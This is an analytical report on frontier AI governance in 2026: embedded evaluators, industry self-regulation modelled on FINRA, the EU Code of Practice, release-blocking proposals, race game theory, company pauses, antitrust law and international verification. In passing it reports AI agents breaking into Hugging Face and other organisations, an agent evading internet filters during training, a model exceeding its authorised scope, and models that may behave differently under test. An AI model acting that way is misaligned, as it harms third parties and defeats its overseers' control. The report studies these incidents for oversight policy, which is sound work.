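Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a more intrusive check by *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with access like an employee's and can follow training and internal use as well as test finished models. This would cover agents never released to the public, like the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

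On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, checking whether its models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will examine training, tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and records of internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that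 the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

The terms are still better than those the companies reportedly wanted at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited sources who said that in early October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms.

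Another problem is that evaluators can depend financially on the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. Their concern is reasonable, because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic.

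Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and if so, evaluators will learn less. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help, and both Anthropic and OpenAI support it, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

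Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. A year after the first White House commitments of July 2023, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found better testing and more watermarks on AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' answers, said it wasn't clear whether they would have made the same changes anyway. Promises have some legal force in the United States because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but this also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

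If nobody publishes the reports, outsiders may be unable to tell a lenient audit from a strict one. The earliest signs of failure would probably be in companies' contracts with auditors. A company might name its auditor without saying what the auditor may examine, or replace an evaluator soon after a critical finding.

### An industry body under a public regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for US securities firms. It covers every broker-dealer that does business with the public, more than 3,300 firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. The arrangement works like this:

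1. An industry group applies to the SEC for registration. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC has to publish notice of the application and let outsiders comment.
2. The registered body drafts rules, and the SEC approves or rejects each one. The SEC can also add to the rules or delete parts of them.
3. The body's staff examine member firms and bring cases against those that break the rules.
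4. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. It ordered $75.6 million in fines and repayments of improper profits, and $24 million in compensation for customers. It expelled four firms and barred 182 people from the industry. From 2020 to 2024 it expelled 19 firms and imposed 1,102 bars on individuals. The number of cases is a poor measure of strictness. A law firm that keeps its own count found that cases fell 22 percent from 2024 to 2025 while total sanctions rose 77 percent, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, so it doesn't depend on punishing members to pay its staff.

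FINRA's fines and repayments in 2024 averaged about $104,000 per case, which a large AI developer would hardly notice. Expulsion is a much stronger threat, but it works at FINRA partly because the market can easily do without one of its 3,300 firms. An AI body with half a dozen members could hardly expel Google, but it might find it easier to punish individuals. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that the body could license the safety officers who sign off on a company's tests. An officer who signed a false statement could then lose the licence without any customer losing a service.

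A regulator that supervises an industry body also needs oversight. *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in three years. In fiscal year 2023 the SEC made no findings at or above a certain level of seriousness. That may mean FINRA is well run or that the SEC is lenient, and the public can't tell which because the SEC deemed its specific findings too sensitive to publish.

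Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) applies this model to AI. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that industry would fund and a federal department would oversee. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model could be defined as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, attest to FARO that it had followed that framework. Private auditors would check compliance with the framework once a year.

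Google's plan is much less strict than FINRA's system. The auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. Google expects stricter audits of the models themselves once good standards exist. The auditors would work from a standard set of documents, the company could respond to problems before the report became final, and the report would go to FARO in confidence. These protections make sense because an audit can expose security weaknesses and trade secrets, but together they mean that the public might never hear of a failure. Google's head of global affairs also calls the audits "voluntary" in his summary (Walker, 2026).

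Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that the board would have to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A board with that instruction could come to treat a company's release date as a national interest. This is a serious flaw, but Congress could easily remove it by making safety the board's only purpose.

Enforcement is harder to fix. Thomas notes that existing proposals leave out who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke a rule. He proposes that the industry body's own examiners audit a developer from training onwards, and that even models for internal use have to pass safety tests. The public agency above the body would keep the power to impose large fines or suspend a model. It could also set the body a deadline for a new rule, and write the rule itself if the body's response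 was inadequate.

That last power matters because members have little reason to keep improving the rules. Thomas thinks their best strategy is to write one set that satisfies the law and then stop. Signs of this would be standards that stay the same while the models change, or an agency that approves every proposal without editing it. The other danger is political control, since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the body's board for independence. He wants a majority of board members to come from outside the industry, and only the board to be able to remove them.

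None of this exists yet for AI, and SAFA as planned would have no public agency above it.

### A code backed by law

The EU gives legal force to a code that companies helped to write. About two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the full Code of Practice by August 2025, when the duties it covers began to apply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

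A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta, which did not sign, has to show this another way and can expect more questions.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider and test its models, with outside experts if necessary. It can tell the provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

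For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. That is about 11 days of sales, and about 16 times the $74.2 million that FINRA imposed in fines on the whole US securities industry in 2025. If the Commission has a one-in-four chance of noticing a breach, the expected fine is at most $300 million, and a company that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early might take the risk. The power to withdraw the model would then matter more than the fine.

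The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so nobody can yet say how well they work. The main weakness is that the Commission could be enforcing risk tiers that companies have set too low. It also has to regulate American companies while the US government objects to foreign rules. If the system started to fail, the Commission would probably keep asking for documents but never test a model or reach a decision.

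### The power to block a release

Under the EU system, a company can release a model without asking permission, whereas a licensing system requires it to wait for approval. The five large American developers disagree about whether any public body should be able to refuse approval.

| Company | Could a public body stop a release? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Assessors, possibly assigned at random |
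| **Microsoft** (2023 proposal) | Yes, by refusing a licence | Tests as part of licensing |
| **Google** | No; the developer certifies its own compliance | Yearly audits |
| **OpenAI** | No; a public body tests and makes recommendations | Independent audits |
| **Meta** | No | Not mentioned |

Pielemeier and colleagues compiled most of these positions from the companies' own policy statements. Microsoft's plan would also require licences for the data centres where developers train models, so a regulator could act before a dangerous model existed. The plan is from 2023, and Microsoft may want something different now.

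Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and only a federal court in Washington could grant it.

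A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has good reason to want one, because in mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to disable Fable 5, then lifted them after informal negotiations. But "imminent" is a demanding test for a new technology. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it was describing an ability, and the government would have struggled to prove that anyone was about to use that ability for a billion-dollar attack. If developers kept reporting dangerous abilities and the department never went to court, that would be an early sign that the test was too strict.

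OpenAI wants CAISI, the US testing centre, to run mandatory evaluations of the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. One argument for this limit is that a testing body with a veto could become a general licensing office and delay every new model. But OpenAI doesn't make clear what should happen if the tests suggest that a model is too dangerous and its developer disagrees.

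Meta rejects any review before release. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He would instead give the government models that are still being trained, along with technical staff. The advantage is that officials would see a model earlier than under Google's or OpenAI's plan, but they would have no power to act on what they saw.

The US government has already been blocking models without a licensing law. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A blocking power can also fail this way, when a government uses it without stating its criteria. Outsiders notice the problem when a company postpones a model and nobody publishes a reason. Other countries struggle to recognise unwritten criteria, since they can't compare them with their own.

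As of November, none of the bills in Congress that would require audits or testing had become law. Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the draft as part of a wider search for a federal approach. Senator Maria Cantwell had her own framework by October.

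Much of the argument is about whether a federal law should override state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it should, because different rules in each state are costly and confusing. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, it calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would adopt what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have in common. Anthropic would accept a federal override only if the federal law were at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal.

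The three state laws are the main binding American rules on frontier safety, so a weak federal law that replaced them would reduce enforcement. The state laws aren't very strong either. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which the company with $40 billion in annual turnover takes in about every 13 minutes. Illinois's law may matter more, because it will require the independent audits that are only promised under the White House accord. The value of those audits will depend on who may carry them out and what the auditors can see.

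### How a national rule reaches abroad

A government can rarely inspect a developer in another country, but it can decide what that developer may sell within its borders. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, and a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Thomas suggests a similar approach for the United States, under which cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign model until the supervised industry body had certified it. This would work better for businesses than for individuals, who can often get around a block, but Thomas expects businesses to account for most of the use and much of the risk.

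Open-weight models weaken this kind of control because people can run their own copies without a cloud company. Thomas proposes a public register of tested open-weight models. A company offering an open-weight model would have to choose one from the register and declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. That could work for a bank or a hospital, but criminals would ignore it.

Market access also gives a government little power over models that a company uses only internally, because the company isn't selling them. The White House accord is the weakest design legally, but it has an advantage in this one respect because it covers models during training, and embedded evaluators can examine internal use. A law could do the same if it applied from the start of training, as Thomas suggests, but only the country where the company trains the model could easily enforce it.

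The developer can also leave the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Few companies would abandon the whole European market to avoid a rule, but a smaller country has less influence. If the $40 billion company has annual sales of $200 million in one country, and that country copies the EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion, a single fine could equal six years of sales there. The company might leave unless compliance was cheap and the rules were clear. Countries in this position would do better to adopt the same rule together, so that a company would have to leave all their markets to avoid it.

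Google proposes mutual recognition, under which other governments would automatically accept any model that FARO had verified. But the audit reports would be confidential, so an Australian regulator would have to accept the American result without seeing the evidence. Before agreeing, other governments could reasonably ask to read the reports and to keep the right to suspend a model that had caused harm in their country.

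## Slowing or stopping development when a limit is reached

When a regulator suspends a model, the developer has to comply. Where no regulator has that power, the developer has to decide for itself whether to slow down, and its rivals gain customers and time while it waits. Slowing down is therefore the hardest of the seven tasks for companies to do voluntarily.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two equally able developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

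A developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each developer still gains by breaking it. An expected penalty above 1 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If outsiders detect only 25 percent of breaches, the penalty for a detected breach must exceed 4, the full payoff from racing alone.

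Now suppose a lone racer gets only 2, perhaps because its rushed model causes an accident that drives customers away. A company that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, since 3 is better than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it still races, since 1 is better than 0. With these numbers, a company does best to hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Both companies will therefore hold back if they trust each other to, or if each gives a signal that a company planning to race couldn't easily fake, such as letting outsiders watch its training.

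| | If racing alone pays best | If racing alone backfires |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **One races alone** | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2, other 0 |
| **Both race** | 1 each | 1 each |
| **What restraint needs** | An expected penalty above 1 | Trust or a credible signal |

People disagree about company-led restraint partly because they disagree about which of these games the companies are playing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract the best staff and rivals copy them. As evidence, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that new recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. If that effect is strong, racing alone is less attractive. But a company gives up much less by copying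 a practice that helps with hiring than by losing months of development.

Modelling AI development as a race goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If a team has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.7 and takes no precautions, the team can choose a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win. If the rival improves to 0.8, that limit falls to just under 0.1. Close races are therefore more dangerous, and a company with a large lead can hold back with the least risk of losing.

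Later papers differ on how far fear of a catastrophe would restrain the players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be, because each is so afraid of coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because a player that races makes its opponents more likely to race, which harms its own interests.

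*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead countries to a moratorium. According to a summary of the model in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, this depends on how far ahead the leader is, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and whether the prize exists. Depending on these conditions, both countries may pause or both may race. They can also both prefer to pause but fear being exploited, or the leader may pause while the laggard speeds up to close the gap.

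### What companies did in 2026

Companies slowed down or stopped some of their work several times in 2026. In every case below, the company made the decision itself.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Did a rival slow in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic drops its pledge to pause** (February) | A rewrite of its safety policy | No end date | Not applicable |
| **OpenAI pauses some training** (August) | The Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | None known |
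| **Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and riskier training environments** (August) | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | None known |
| **OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models** (September) | An agent got round internet restrictions during training | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards | None known |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra** (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date reported | None known |
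| **Anthropic delays training its next model** (November) | A higher standard for security and alignment; no incident | At least six weeks | None known by early December |

Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the company's February policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues would predict this, since only a company that is well ahead can stop without losing the race. It is also a poor rule for public safety, because companies are most tempted to skimp on safety when the race is close.

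OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic's halt came in the same month, but it followed break-ins by its models, so it is hard to read as a response to OpenAI's pause.

The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. Accounts of the trigger differ. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's report cited a training run on 20 September in which an agent got past a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real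 competitive cost" and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

OpenAI's restraint was not enough to stop its rivals from releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The dates don't prove that either company was exploiting OpenAI's pause, since both must have prepared their releases well in advance.

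Anthropic's November delay is the best example of voluntary restraint, because no accident forced it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is postponing the first and largest stage of training until January and moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

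*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. The pause goes further than Anthropic's February policy seems to require. But the company was also well placed to absorb the delay, and nobody yet knows whether it would accept a second one if a rival overtook it.

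Companies also differ about what they are willing to slow. Elon Musk endorsed pacing but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release protects people from misuse by customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face or Services Australia, because the agents that broke into their systems were internal. A company can also use an unreleased model to build a more capable one, so the race can continue without any new products.

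### Who wants to slow down, and who doesn't

By late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They argue that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). This is a modest request, because having the option to slow down doesn't commit anyone to use it. But the option will be available in a crisis only if someone has already built the necessary tests, legal powers and means of verification.

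*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the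 risk.

Amodei's forecast of a captured internet within a year is the weakest part of his case. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he got there from one test with the safeguards off. But his argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on that forecast. If AI makes each new generation arrive sooner, there is less time to test it, even if no botnet ever appears.

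Critics also question Dario Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could preserve its lead. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, adds the familiar complaint that regulation favours established companies. These are good reasons to keep Anthropic from setting the limits, but weaker reasons to reject limits altogether, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

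Others think Amodei asks for too little. His November essay rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts the last point without defending it. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, since the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause that leaves them out.

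OpenAI has called for global standards led by the United States. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed capability limits to keep superintelligence from getting too far ahead of people. The first limit would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan doesn't say where this limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In terms of the game, OpenAI has proposed a rule without a penalty, which works only if racing alone leaves the racer worse off.

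Mark Zuckerberg thinks an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary and fears that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-month delay would not erase a lead of at least six months, though repeated delays might. Zuckerberg has said that Meta held back its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, so he accepts some delays but objects to anyone else having a say in their timing.

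President Trump objects that "whoever wins AI wins," a remark quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the prize is that large, a lone racer gets far more than 4, and no realistic penalty will deter anyone. Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's argument answers Trump's question, but it also gives him another reason to distrust the companies.

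Chinese commentary is just as suspicious. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and keep it out of global AI governance, Alberto reports. Amodei makes this suspicion more plausible by asking for tighter controls on chip sales to China along with a slowdown. The New Indian Express draws a different lesson from the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it is short of chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing could do more for a slowdown than another export control, although export controls might still lengthen the American lead.

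### Why competition law gets in the way

Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including plain restrictions on output, as illegal regardless of their purpose. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A pact to slow development could count as a restriction on output, because customers would get fewer or later models. If a court classified it that way, a good safety argument probably wouldn't make it legal.

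In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous should take that argument to Congress.

The legal risk of a pact between companies depends on its terms. According to Holland & Knight, companies take much less risk by funding safety research together, while each sets its own timetable, than by jointly limiting computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. But those limits are the ones that would slow development. A US law on joint research offers some protection, though it would be hard to argue that a promise to do less research counts as joint research.

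Amodei has asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, explains that governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. OpenAI believes the companies need no exemption. Amodei and OpenAI could both be right about different agreements. Rivals can probably share a testing method or warn each other about a flaw without special permission, but a joint ceiling on training is legally much riskier.

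US officials have been reserved about exempting AI companies from competition law. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, already suspects the companies of trying to shut out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". An exemption would be risky because companies that meet to discuss the speed of development could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. Officials could reduce that risk by attending the meetings, publishing the minutes and setting an end date.

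An American exemption would not protect companies abroad either. Constantin reports that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies with European customers would have to judge for themselves whether a slowdown was lawful there, and a regulator might later disagree.

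A law that sets the same limit for every developer avoids most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a pact. It would also bind Meta. The American Conservative quotes Amodei calling regulation of all leading US companies the "most effective method of pacing". In November he outlined a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, Diario TI reports. That is at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

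### What states would have to verify

A national law would not bind a foreign rival, so a lasting slowdown would eventually need an agreement between states, above all the United States and China. The two have opened a dialogue on AI, but neither has accepted a limit on the pace of development. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, which he compares with SALT, the US-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles.

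Satellites cannot detect AI self-improvement the way they could count missile silos. As The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. States negotiating about AI will probably also have to start with what they can observe.

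| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders can check now | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Public releases** | Whether a model is on sale | Internal use |
| **Large data centres** | Buildings and power supply, from satellite images and public records | What the computers are doing |
| **Size of a training run** | The developer's records, if it opens them | Hidden runs, or one run divided between sites |
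| **AI improving AI** | Some of it, through evaluators inside the company | The overall rate, which has no agreed measure |
| **Safeguards before a threshold** | Test results, if the developer cooperates | A model that behaves differently during tests |

Inspectors could have little time to catch a training run before it passes the limit. Suppose the agreement bans any run above 10^26 operations, and a data centre has 100,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips would carry out 4 × 10^19 operations a second and pass the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who came every three months could miss the whole run.

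Technical checks might help. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the run and check whether the developer had described it truthfully. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and no international agreement yet gives them that access. Embedded evaluators are more feasible now, but they work only by invitation. Beijing is unlikely to rely on evaluators paid by Anthropic, and Washington is just as unlikely to rely on Chinese evaluators.

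OpenAI took a smaller step when it decided to publish how well its models predict text, despite the commercial sensitivity. Outsiders can't verify the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code, according to Diario TI. The figures also measure what the models can do, but a rival deciding whether to hold back needs evidence that OpenAI is holding back too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that learns it is slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. It would be more useful for a company to publish which training runs it has postponed and let an evaluator confirm the postponements.

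No court could fine a superpower, so the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side starts racing again. In the game where a side does best by racing alone, a cheat gains 1 in the first round and then loses 2 in every later round, because both sides then get 1 instead of 3. That is a strong deterrent if the other side notices quickly and the race continues for many rounds. It fails if one round of cheating is enough to win for good, which is what both governments fear about self-improving AI. Faster detection would help, and so would starting the agreement before either side believes that a few months of secret development could decide the race.
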